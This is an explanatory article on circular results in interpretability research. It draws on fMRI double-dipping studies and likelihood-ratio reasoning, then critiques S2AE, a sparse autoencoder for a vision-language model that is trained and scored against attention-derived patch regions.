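# Circular results when interpretability tools borrow structure from the model they explain

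## What an explainer can borrow, and when a result becomes circular

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows, so researchers have to infer them from the numbers inside it. They usually train or compute a second object, such as a small classifier or a dictionary of directions, and draw their conclusions from that. The network under study is the *target model*, and the second object is the *explainer*.

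Some explainers are built with information from the target model beyond the numbers they describe. A builder who suspects that the model's internals already contain a useful grouping of its inputs, or a useful ranking of its parts, can compute that grouping or ranking and design the explainer around it. A *borrowed prior* is an assumption built into the explainer that was computed from the target model's own attention, activations, gradients, outputs or weights. Borrowing can make explanations tidier, but it can also lead to a *circular result*, a finding that would have appeared whether or not the claim about the target model is true, because the same signal shaped both the explainer and the score.

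### The signals inside a network

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models. A transformer cuts its input into pieces (tokens for text, square patches for images) and keeps a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each piece, which it updates layer by layer. The activations at one layer and one position form a vector $h$, often with thousands of entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this vector as a running total. It starts as a representation of the input piece alone, and every component of every layer adds to it.

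*Attention* is the step in which a position gathers information from other positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies the activation at position $t$ by learned matrices to get a query vector $q_t$, a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$. The attention weight that position $t$ gives to position $t'$ is

$$A_{t,t'} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_{t'} / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{s} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_{s} / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}$$

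where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. This is the softmax function. It makes every weight positive and makes the weights of any one position add up to one. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights and, after one more matrix multiplication, adds the result to the activation at position $t$. A weight of 0.3 means that one value vector had a 30% share in one average.

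A *gradient* is a rate of change. If $y$ is the model's score for the answer "dog" and $h_i$ is one entry of an activation vector, then $\partial y / \partial h_i$ is the speed at which $y$ moves when $h_i$ moves a little. Adding up such terms gives an estimate of what a change to the whole vector would do:

$$\Delta y \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i}\, \Delta h_i$$

The estimate is good for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones, such as setting an activation to zero. Outputs are the model's answers or its probabilities for them, and weights are the learned numbers in its matrices.

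### Sparse autoencoders, probes and attribution

Single entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret, because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that rewrites the whole vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

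ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$, together with its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is one *latent*: the column is a direction in activation space, and the entry is the strength of that direction for the input at hand. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of $z$, which favours solutions where most of them are zero. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Many recent SAEs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries.

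This loss doesn't refer to concepts. A person or a language model names each latent afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest and describing what they have in common. Barez and colleagues explain that builders usually fix the length of each decoder column, because otherwise training can shrink $z$ and lengthen the columns to match. Without that constraint, even the simplest explainer can lower its sparsity penalty while the reconstruction stays the same and the code gets no sparser.

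A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from the target model's activations $h$. It usually computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and a researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on labeled examples, such as sentences marked as true or false. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain enough information to tell the labels apart, but not that the target model uses that information.

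*Attribution* scores each input or component by how much it contributed to an output. The simplest version uses the size of the output's gradient with respect to each pixel or token. Another version, *ablation*, takes more computation. The researcher removes a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to an average value, and runs the model again to see what changes.

### Reading a signal and building it in

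Every explainer has to read the target model. A researcher would learn nothing about the network from a probe that never received its activations, and an SAE is designed to be a compressed description of activations. Reading the model in this way doesn't determine the result in advance. If a latent is active only over the dogs in a set of photographs, that result depends on the activations, which could have been different enough that no latent behaved this way.

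A result can become circular when the builder computes something from the target model and makes the explainer conform to it. Suppose the builder sorts the image patches into groups using the model's own signals, then penalises any latent whose activity spreads over several groups. If a latent fits one group neatly, that is now partly because of the penalty. Sparsity is also an assumption and can mislead, but it comes from the builder rather than the target model, so agreement between a sparse code and the model is at least agreement between two different things.

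A borrowed signal can enter at seven places.

| Entry point | What the builder takes from the target model | What this can settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | Gradients that weight the reconstruction error, or outputs for the explainer to reproduce | Which parts of the activations the explainer describes well |
| Penalty or grouping | Groups of patches, tokens or inputs computed from attention or activations | Where, and with what else, a latent switches on |
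| Initial weights | A copy of the model's weights as the starting point of training | What the explainer can do before it has learned to explain |
| Copied components | Layers or matrices that stay inside the explainer | The terms in which an explanation can come out |
| Choice of examples to show | A ranking of inputs by one of the model's signals | What people see when they name a latent |
| Labels | The model's own answers, used as the truth for a probe | What counts as a correct reading |
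| Final score | Reference regions, rankings or answers computed from the model | What counts as success |

The same signal can enter at several of these points. Liao, Yang and Wei (*When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, 2026) derive patch groups largely from a vision-language model's attention, then use them in the training penalty, the choice of example images and the reference regions for the score. A prior can also spread from one tool to another. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces a vision-language model's behaviour back to its training examples, adapts the same grouping for its own SAE. Copying weights is even more common. Barez and colleagues note that researchers who fine-tune one language model to describe another's activations typically start from a copy of the target, because this usually works better than starting from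 a different model.

### Double dipping

Neuroscientists faced this kind of error well before interpretability researchers did. A functional MRI scan records a blood-oxygen signal from tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Studies commonly select the voxels that respond to some condition and analyse only those. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues criticised using the same data for both the selection and the analysis, which they called double dipping. It distorts the result whenever the final statistic would depend on the selection criterion even if there were no real effect.

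Their main demonstration used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team first used all the scanner runs to select voxels that distinguished any two conditions. They then split the runs, training a simple decoder on the odd ones and testing it on the even ones. The decoder recovered both the category of the object and the judgement task with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they put random numbers through the same steps, they got equivalent accuracies.

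When they repeated the selection without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, task decoding also fell to chance, but category decoding fell only to about 75% and remained significant. The original task result was an artefact and the category result was real but inflated, yet the first analysis had given both about the same accuracy. A circular result can be true, but the circular analysis can't establish whether it is.

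Careful statistics at the selection stage do not remove the problem. In a simulation by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, a patch of brain responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the patch by looking for voxels with more activity under A than under D, with full correction for the number of voxels tested, and then compared A with B inside it. There was no true difference between A and B, but 20 of 100 simulated experiments showed a significant difference, when about 5 would be expected by chance. Some voxels had been selected partly because noise happened to favour A.

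Of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, since a claim may not rest on the distorted number. But they called circularity "the error that beautifies results", because it makes the data look more like what the researchers were looking for, and such results are easier to publish. They also counted weighting and sorting as forms of selection, which matters here because the builder of an explainer is more likely to weight activations by a gradient than to discard some. Grouping can also make a result circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who split neurons by their baseline activity and then find that the two groups respond differently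 to a treatment.

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) examined the size of published correlations between personality measures and brain activity. Both kinds of measurement contain error. With typical reliabilities of 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for brain scans, even a perfect underlying relation should produce a correlation of just under 0.75, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Many papers reported higher correlations. The team contacted the researchers behind 55 articles and got details on 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had picked voxels because they correlated with the personality measure and had then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

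To show what this does, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments on pure noise, each with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels. The selected voxels correlated very strongly with a "personality" score that was also random. They also searched 3,315 New York stocks and found a set whose prices over ten days correlated at −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

A reply to the critique, *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), argued that a search over the whole brain is a valid one-step way of finding regions with a reliable correlation, and that the survey had only asked how researchers described and plotted their data afterwards. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Vul and colleagues accept that a properly corrected search can in principle establish that some correlation exists, though they doubt that many studies corrected properly. But the search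 cannot give an unbiased estimate of the correlation's size, so the 0.88 can be decent evidence that a relation exists without being any evidence that it is nearly perfect.

### Ten thousand latents and one label

The same arithmetic applies to SAEs. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents, and half of 100 example texts carry a label such as "contains a legal argument". If no latent is related to the label, the latents' correlations with it will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{99}$, or about 0.10. The largest of 10,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average between 3.8 and 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the most correlated latent will have a correlation of about 0.38 with the label.

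Taken alone, a correlation of 0.38 over 100 examples has a p-value of about one in ten thousand. But a researcher who checks 10,000 latents should expect about one to reach that strength by chance, in either direction. On 100 fresh examples, that latent has an expected correlation of zero, and the measured value will usually fall between −0.2 and 0.2.

The search is also bad at finding latents that do track the label. If a latent's true correlation with the label is 0.3, its measured correlation will scatter around that value by nearly 0.1, and roughly four times in five some unrelated latent will rank above it.

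Splitting the data fixes this. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranks latents on one set of particle events by how well each separates events with a property from events without it, then measures the chosen latents again on a separate set. It also compares each candidate with other latents that fire about as often, because firing rate alone can affect a latent's score. Only after these checks are the latents changed to see whether the model's predictions change too. Without such controls, raw correlations can look far better than they are. In *Latent space projections and atlases* (2025), associations between the latent features of a brain-scan autoencoder and regions of anatomy shrank in every group comparison after significance tests and a correction for neighbouring regions.

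More data also helps. With 10,000 examples instead of 100, the best unrelated latent would reach only about 0.04. Neither remedy is enough for a borrowed prior, because noise doesn't cause that problem.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, defines a circular analysis as one that tests a model in a way that almost always accepts it, and then accepts the model because it passed. Double dipping does this with noise, but an analysis can also do it with existing knowledge, by testing a new idea against a rival too weak to include what is already known. His made-up example is "cosmicity", the resemblance of a system to the universe. Brains have high cosmicity because, like the universe, they contain billions of nested, interacting elements. Compared with a random network, every new brain would show highly significant cosmicity. The result would replicate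 perfectly but add nothing to what anatomists already knew. Rubinov estimates that this problem has affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade.

An explainer with a borrowed prior can be in the same position. Suppose a builder clusters inputs by the target model's activations, trains latents to respect the clusters, and then reports that the latents match clusters computed in the same way on inputs not used in training. The new inputs rule out a lucky fit to noise but not the shared source, since the same model produces their activations too. A *null model* could help. This is a version of the target model, the prior or the explainer with the claimed structure removed and the rest unchanged. If the match is just as good with the null model, the claimed structure did not produce the match.

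### When a score supports a claim

For noise, Kriegeskorte and colleagues put the matter as a question: if the data held nothing but noise, and the researchers searched them just as they did, how probable is an effect at least this strong? That is half of what a reader needs. The other half is the probability of the score if the claim is true. A score supports a claim only if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule turns this into a quantity. For a claim $C$ and a score $S$,

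$$\frac{P(C \mid S)}{P(\text{not } C \mid S)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(S \mid C)}{P(S \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the whole contribution of the evidence.

Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to the claim that a certain latent represents sarcasm, and the explainer then gets a high score. Suppose also that 90% of true claims of this sort get high scores, but so do 85% of false ones, because training pushes every latent towards a high score. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so the reader's probability should rise only to $0.90/(0.90+0.85)$, or about 51%. If true claims passed a stricter test 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time, the ratio would be 4, and a pass would raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

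The useless test confirms true claims more often than the other test does, so it would rank higher on that measure alone. Repeating it helps little. Ten passes would raise the reader's confidence in a claim to 64% if the runs were independent, but runs that share a borrowed prior are not independent.

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly for a real explainer, but a good baseline can show when the ratio is close to one. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) examined verbalisers, which are language models that receive a target model's activations and answer questions about them. Researchers had tested these tools on facts like the currency of a country mentioned in the input, and had taken high scores as a sign that the tools draw on the target's internal knowledge. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to the same kind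 of language model, but with the plain input text instead of the activations.

With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbaliser, the best verbalisation method and the baseline both averaged 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the method scored 0.61 and the baseline 0.68. A tool that gained nothing from the target's internals beyond the input text could do just as well, so the score cannot support the claim that the method gained more. The score can look independent because the reference answers were facts about the world, not computed from the target model. It still fails the criterion because the verbaliser was a copy of the target and already contained the facts that the benchmark tested.

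A score can also be uninformative without a borrowed prior. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested common SAE benchmarks in a setting where the correct latents are known. One benchmark, based on small classifiers that read a few latents at a time, tracked the true quality of the SAEs reasonably well. Scores on another, TPP, did not correlate with how well the learned latents matched the true ones.

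The criterion is hard to apply because a claim can be false in many ways, and a score may detect only some of them. If a latent does not stand for sarcasm, it may stand for exclamation marks, a certain website, or nothing at all. A test on random text would rule out the possibility that it stands for nothing, but not that it stands for exclamation marks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper prompted by the plausible explanations that standard methods produce even for randomly initialised networks, asks researchers to name the alternatives they are testing against. It also lists a mismatch between what a score measures and what the claim is about as a failure separate from statistical error. Its example is reporting that a probe can read a concept from the activations as evidence that the network computes the concept.

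### Prior, score and claim

An experiment with a gradient-based prior shows how much a result can depend on the pairing of prior and test. *Attribution* scores use gradients to estimate how far the output would move if a latent were set to zero, without removing it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) used these scores to choose sets of up to ten latents. It chose rival sets of the same size by other rules, including correlation with the task label, a rank test and classifier coefficients. The attribution sets and these three kinds of rival set were chosen using only training folds of the data. The paper then ablated every set on a held-out fold and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. The attribution sets had larger effects than all three kinds of rival set in all 28 combinations of model and task.

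If the researchers had ranked the sets by their estimated effect on the training folds, attribution would have won by construction, because its sets maximise that estimate. That win would not have supported the claim that these latents influence the output. The researchers instead scored the sets by ablation on held-out data, where attribution's advantage could have vanished if the gradient estimate had broken down under full removal of the latents, or if the selection had overfitted the training folds. The advantage persisted, which is real support for the claim even though the prior came directly from the target model. The same result is almost no evidence that each chosen latent represents one recognisable concept, because removing a latent that mixes several concepts can change the output just as much.

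Circularity depends on the prior, the score and the claim together, so a borrowed prior is not circular in itself. Changing any one of the three can create circularity or remove it. In the earlier example, the builder trains latents to respect clusters of activations. The finding that the latents match the clusters is almost no evidence about the target model. But suppose the builder also reports that the SAE reconstructs the activations as accurately as one trained without the clusters, at the same level of sparsity. The clustering penalty did not help produce that result and, if anything, made it harder to achieve. The result supports the modest claim that the activations can be described in this way with little loss of accuracy, and it could easily have gone the other way.

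## A worked case: an SAE trained on groups taken from attention

S2AE (structured sparse autoencoder), the method from Liao and colleagues mentioned earlier, uses the same patch groups from training through scoring. The target model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. The team trained one SAE on each of layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. Each SAE uses the same 114,688 latents for image patches and text tokens.

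Liao and colleagues criticize ordinary SAEs for latents that extend past the edges of objects. A latent that covers a park bench may also cover some of the grass. An ordinary SAE reconstructs each patch separately, so its loss doesn't penalize a latent for covering more than one object or only part of one. S2AE adds two penalties that do this, but they require each image to be divided into regions. Liao and colleagues had no hand-drawn regions, so they computed them mainly from the target model's attention.

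### The two penalties

The first penalty is a form of *group sparsity*, which makes the members of a predefined group switch on and off together. Bach, Mairal and colleagues (2011), in *Structured sparsity through convex optimization*, describe the standard version, the group lasso. It divides the entries of a vector $w$ into groups and adds up the lengths of the groups:

$$\Omega(w) = \sum_{g} \lVert w_g \rVert_2$$

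Because a length involves a square root, the first active entry in a group adds the most to the penalty. If every active entry has the value 1, the first adds 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. Training therefore tends to use a whole group or leave all of it at zero. According to Bach and colleagues, this can improve a model's predictions or make it easier to interpret when the groups are relevant to the problem. Their examples take the groups from knowledge about the world, such as the order of measurements along a genome in a study of tumours.

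The second penalty has the opposite effect. *Exclusive Lasso for Multi-task Feature Selection* (Zhou, Jin and Hoi, 2010) proposed it to make the members of a group compete with each other. The penalty squares the sum of the members' sizes in each group, so a second active member adds more to it than the first. *Combined Group and Exclusive Sparsity for Deep Neural Networks* (Yoon and Hwang, 2017) applied both penalties to neural network weights to make the networks more compact.

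S2AE applies them to the activations of an SAE. Let $Z_{p,j}$ be 1 if latent $j$ is active on patch $p$ and 0 if it is not. The presence of latent $j$ in region $g$ is

$$s_j^g = \sqrt{\sum_{p \in g} Z_{p,j}^2}$$

With $G$ regions and $N$ latents, the group penalty and the exclusive penalty are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gs}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\sum_{j} s_j^g, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{es}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{g} s_j^g\Big)^2$$

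Without the averaging, one latent active on all four patches of a four-patch region gives a group penalty of $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four latents active on one patch each give $1+1+1+1 = 4$. The group penalty thus favours a latent that covers the whole region.

With two regions, a latent that is active on one patch in each has an exclusive penalty of $(1+1)^2 = 4$. Two latents that each keep to one region have a total penalty of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. The exclusive penalty is therefore lower when latents stay inside one region, and each further region a latent is active in adds more than the one before. Within a region, the penalty doesn't depend on how the active patches are divided among latents. One latent on four patches has a penalty of $(\sqrt{4})^2 = 4$, the same as the total for four latents on one patch each.

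SAE activations can be positive numbers of any size. Liao and colleagues convert them to zeros and ones for the penalties, so that the penalties affect where a latent is active but not how strongly. This conversion has no useful gradient, so during training they pass the gradient through as if the binary value were the activation itself. They add the exclusive penalty (weight 0.1) and the group penalty (weight 0.01) to an ordinary SAE loss.

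### From attention to twenty regions

For each image, the method takes the attention weights between all pairs of patches and averages them over the model's layers. The weight from patch $p$ to patch $q$ can differ from the weight from $q$ to $p$, so the method adds the two. It then flips the sign of the sum and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The result is a distance $d^A$ that is small for patches that attend strongly to each other.

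Regions built from attention alone contained stray patches far from the rest. To remove them, Liao and colleagues bring in the distance $d^S$ between patches on the image grid, counted in horizontal and vertical steps and also rescaled:

$$d_{p,q} = d^A_{p,q} \cdot \left(d^S_{p,q}\right)^{0.02}$$

The exponent makes the spatial factor very weak. On a 24 by 24 grid of patches, the factor is about 0.93 for two neighbours and 1 for the farthest pair. It can still matter, because attention is usually concentrated on a few patches, so most pairs have an attention distance close to 1. A difference of 7% can then decide which of them are grouped together.

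The last step is agglomerative clustering. Each patch starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm merges the closest clusters until 20 are left, so every image gets 20 regions, whether it shows a bare wall or a crowded market.

The method uses no information from outside the target model to check whether the regions are objects. The team chose the exponent by measuring how compact the clusters were on 50 images, using both attention distance and spatial distance. A higher exponent made the clusters more compact in space but less compact in attention, so the team picked a value that balanced the two. They averaged attention over all layers instead of using a single layer because the regions looked cleaner. The SAE for layer 5 therefore learns from regions that depend partly on later layers, so a match at layer 5 may reflect something the model computes only after that layer. The next section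 covers the separate dispute over whether attention picks out meaningful regions at all.

### The regions in the main score

The main score measures how well the patches that activate a latent match one of the 20 regions. If $M_j$ is the set of patches where latent $j$ is active and $C_g$ is a region, the score for one image is

$$\text{IoU}_j = \max_{g} \frac{|M_j \cap C_g|}{|M_j \cup C_g|}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a latent is active on 12 patches, and 8 of them are in a region of 10 patches, its IoU with that region is $8/14$, or about 0.57. Liao and colleagues averaged IoU over all active latents in 5,000 images. At layer 15, an ordinary SAE scored 0.516 and S2AE scored 0.594. The average gain across the four layers was about 0.06.

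The regions $C_g$ are the ones used in training, computed in the same way from the same attention. Liao and colleagues call them "endogenous ground truth labels", meaning labels that come from inside the model. The exclusive penalty therefore trains for nearly the same property that the score measures. Suppose a latent is active on 16 patches, half of them in each of two 16-patch regions. Its exclusive penalty is $(\sqrt{8}+\sqrt{8})^2 = 32$ and its overlap is $8/24$, or 0.33. If it is instead active on all 16 patches of one region, the penalty falls to 16 and the overlap rises to 1.

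This arithmetic would be the same if the regions were horizontal stripes. Training might produce a smaller rise with stripes, because an SAE also has to reconstruct the activations, which may not divide that way, but no one has measured this. The rise from 0.516 to 0.594 is likely if the regions are the model's own concepts, and it may be almost as likely if they aren't.

No penalty pushed the ordinary SAE towards the attention regions, so its score of 0.516 suggests that latents and regions have something in common anyway. The reason could simply be position, since neighbouring patches tend to look alike and each region is fairly compact. The score also uses the best match among 20 regions for each latent, which raises it for any set of patches. A baseline of randomly placed, compact groups of patches would show how much of the 0.516 these two effects explain.

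An independent score was available from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), whose *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* supplied S2AE's images and much of its labelling procedure. They had a model describe each latent in words, then gave the words to a separate image segmentation system, which marked the matching objects. The latents' active areas overlapped with these objects by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. The 0.20 isn't comparable with S2AE's 0.594, because the segmentation system had to find the right area from a short phrase, while S2AE's score is the best match between a latent and any of 20 ready-made regions.

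### What each penalty did

Liao and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two penalties or with neither. They measured overlap with the regions as before. They also measured agreement within regions by taking pairs of patches from the same region and dividing the number of latents active on both by the number active on at least one.

| Exclusive penalty | Group penalty | Overlap with regions | Agreement within regions |
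|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| yes | no | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| no | yes | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| yes | yes | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive penalty produced the whole gain in overlap. The group penalty alone left overlap almost unchanged, and adding it to the exclusive penalty reduced overlap. We would expect this pattern from the formulas if the gain came directly from the penalty, since only the exclusive term penalizes a latent for crossing between regions.

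Agreement within regions was lower with both of S2AE's penalties (0.153) than with neither (0.199), although the group penalty is meant to make patches in the same region share latents. Liao and colleagues describe the group penalty as restoring consistency. It does raise agreement from the 0.080 of the exclusive penalty alone, but not to the level of an ordinary SAE. If two patches have 256 active latents each, an agreement of 0.199 means that they share about 85. With 200 active latents each, an agreement of 0.153 means that they share about 53.

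A likely reason is that some latents are active on most of an image. They give any two patches something in common, including two patches from the same region. The exclusive penalty penalizes these latents most, because it squares a sum over up to 20 regions. If training removes them, agreement falls both within and between regions.

This second measure uses the same borrowed regions as the first, so a rise in it would also have been weak evidence. The fall is better evidence because it happened even though one of the penalties pushed the measure up. It counts against the claim that S2AE makes latents more consistent within a region.

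### Choosing the examples

Zhang and colleagues named each latent from the five images with the highest average activation. Liao and colleagues use the ten images with the highest score, which is the latent's average activation multiplied by its overlap with the best-matching region. An image with an activation of 2 and an overlap of 0.8 (a score of 1.6) therefore ranks above one with an activation of 5 and an overlap of 0.2 (a score of 1.0).

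The paper's own illustration of the rule shows the risk. In it, three images activate the same latent. The active patches form a neat area of rice in the first image, cover rice and some of the table in the second, and lie on the background of a shelf similar in colour to the rice in the third. Activation rises from the first image to the third, while overlap falls. The ranking favours the rice, and the paper calls the shelf a spurious activation.

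But the latent named "rice" may stand for a pale colour or a grainy texture, and the shelf would be the best evidence for that. A rule that prefers neat regions tends to remove the images that could show the name to be wrong. Liao and colleagues defend the rule because a labelling model can recognise a complete object more easily than scattered fragments. That is a good reason to use the rule to produce readable names, but those names describe the latent's activations on neat regions and may not fit the rest.

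### A score from an outside encoder

One of the paper's scores, the monosemanticity score, does use another model. It comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025). A latent is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. An encoder separate from the target model turns each image into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of these vectors, weighted by how strongly both images activate the latent. Liao and colleagues used SigLIP 2, an encoder for images and text, and applied it to the active patches and words.

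S2AE's vision score uses an external encoder, but its example images are not an independent sample because the attention regions helped to select them. The team ranked the text examples by activation alone. Pach and colleagues computed their score over a large and varied set of unseen images, because a fixed number of top images doesn't suit every latent.

The vision results depend on the kind of latent. The labelling models looked separately for a common theme in each latent's image examples and in its text examples. Latents with both themes count as multimodal, and those with only an image theme count as vision-only. The pooled column below averages the two published scores, weighted by the share of latents in each class. In every cell, the first number is for the ordinary SAE and the second is for S2AE.

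| Layer | Multimodal share | Vision score, multimodal | Vision-only share | Vision score, vision-only | Vision score, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 0.510 → 0.546 | 18% → 26% | 0.495 → 0.517 | 0.507 → 0.538 |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 0.501 → 0.534 | 19% → 50% | 0.487 → 0.445 | 0.498 → 0.489 |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 0.492 → 0.518 | 27% → 58% | 0.479 → 0.441 | 0.488 → 0.473 |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 0.490 → 0.501 | 27% → 42% | 0.470 → 0.454 | 0.484 → 0.481 |

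Liao and colleagues emphasise the multimodal latents, whose vision score is higher under S2AE than under the ordinary SAE at every layer. The vision-only latents score lower under S2AE at layers 10, 15 and 20, and S2AE has far more of them. When the two classes are combined, S2AE scores higher at layer 5 and slightly lower at the other three layers.

The shift between classes also makes the multimodal gain hard to interpret. Suppose four multimodal latents score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the last one stops having a recognisable text theme. The multimodal average rises from 0.50 to 0.53, although no latent has improved. Something similar could have happened at layer 10, where the multimodal share fell from 77% to 48%. There is no direct way to check, because the two SAEs were trained separately and their latents don't correspond one to one.

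All these differences are small. In a user study by Pach and colleagues, people compared the top images of two latents and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. Their choices matched the scores 55.7% of the time when the scores differed by less than 0.1, which is close to chance, and 93.5% of the time when the difference was above 0.8. An average over thousands of latents can reveal a real difference of 0.03, but a person looking at individual latents would hardly notice it.

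S2AE's sparsity could also account for some of the gains. The ordinary SAE activates 256 latents per patch, while S2AE activates between 180 and 215. Pach and colleagues found that a stricter limit on active latents made latents more monosemantic overall in SAEs trained on a different vision model. An ordinary SAE limited to about 200 active latents would be a fairer comparison.

### Labels from the same family

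The labels come from models closely related to the target model. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct writes the image captions that serve as text examples and describes the masked images. Qwen3-30B-Instruct summarises the descriptions and judges whether a latent's image theme and text theme match.

Versions of the target produced some of the training data for these models. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL rewrote the captions of training images, and a 7-billion-parameter one, the same size as S2AE's target, extracted text and pictures from books. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using Qwen2.5-VL to read PDF-like documents and produce training text for the language models. If the target tends to confuse two kinds of object, these models may confuse them too and label a latent that mixes the two as a single concept.

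The labelling model, Qwen3-VL, is also related to the outside encoder used for scoring, because its vision encoder was initialized from SigLIP 2's published weights. Images that the labelling model represents as similar may therefore be similar in SigLIP 2's representations too. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) states that the target's vision encoder was trained from scratch. SigLIP 2 thus provides a reasonably independent check on the target, but its agreement with the labels is weaker evidence than it seems.

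Both SAEs went through the same labelling, so the relationship between the models gives S2AE no obvious advantage over the ordinary SAE. But the labelling instructions might, because they tell the labelling model to give no description if it sees only a few scattered, noisy spots, and S2AE's penalties suppress scattered spots. The share of latents with an image theme rose from 95% to 98% at layer 5 and by similar amounts elsewhere. Some of those latents may have received a name only because their patches were closer together.

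The team chose this two-step labelling because it produced a theme for 98.8% of latents at layer 5, compared with 66.4% when one model summarised the examples directly. These percentages don't measure how often the themes are right, which human checks would help establish. In the earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o judged 89% of a sample of explanations consistent with the highlighted areas, while human experts accepted 75% of a smaller sample.

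### The defence, and the claims that survive

Liao and colleagues present the use of attention as a strength because an explainer is supposed to describe the target model, and regions drawn by people might reflect human categories that the model doesn't use. They argue that regions taken from the model's attention capture its own object-level logic, so latents that fit these regions are grounded in how the model represents the image and are less likely to be arbitrary products of SAE training.

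The worry about human categories is reasonable, and a low score against hand-drawn objects wouldn't prove that a latent is meaningless. But the argument depends on the regions being the units in which the model represents an image, and that claim needs evidence. High overlap isn't evidence for it, because training rewarded overlap. If attention groups patches for some other reason, S2AE will still learn latents that fit those groups, and the score will rise.

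Their second argument is that reconstruction hardly gets worse. Both SAEs explain more than 99% of the variance in the activations, and S2AE does so with fewer active latents. As with the clustering penalty in the previous section, this result isn't circular. It supports the claim that latents can mostly follow these regions with little loss in reconstruction. But the 99% threshold is lenient, since a drop from 99.9% to 99.1% would multiply the unexplained variance by nine and still leave both numbers above it. Other regions might also work with just as little loss.

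The third and most interesting argument is that the language score of multimodal latents rises at all four layers, even though the penalties apply only to image patches. The score rises from 0.872 to 0.896 at layer 5, for example, and from 0.868 to 0.903 at layer 10. Liao and colleagues suggest that a latent with a clearer visual meaning also becomes clearer in text, because images and text share the same latents. The borrowed regions did not directly shape the text examples or the score, so the score could easily have failed to rise. The gain is good evidence that the penalties changed how the SAE handles text.

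The rise in the average is weaker evidence that the change was an improvement. At layer 10, the share of latents with any recognisable text theme fell from 82% to 50%, so the rise may partly reflect which latents were left. Stricter sparsity is a possible cause here too.

The same problem affects the claim that S2AE makes image and text themes more consistent. Among multimodal latents, the share with matching themes rose at every layer, for example from 32.2% to 34.8% at layer 15. But multimodal latents had become much rarer. As a share of all latents with a theme, those with matching image and text themes fell from about 22% to 14% at layer 15. That share also fell at layers 10 and 20, and rose only at layer 5. The test for a match is also generous, because any score above zero counts and the judge is instructed to give 0.5 to two different breeds of dog. Even so, about two thirds of S2AE's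 multimodal latents fail it, including one with the theme "pug dog" in images and the word "umpire" in text.

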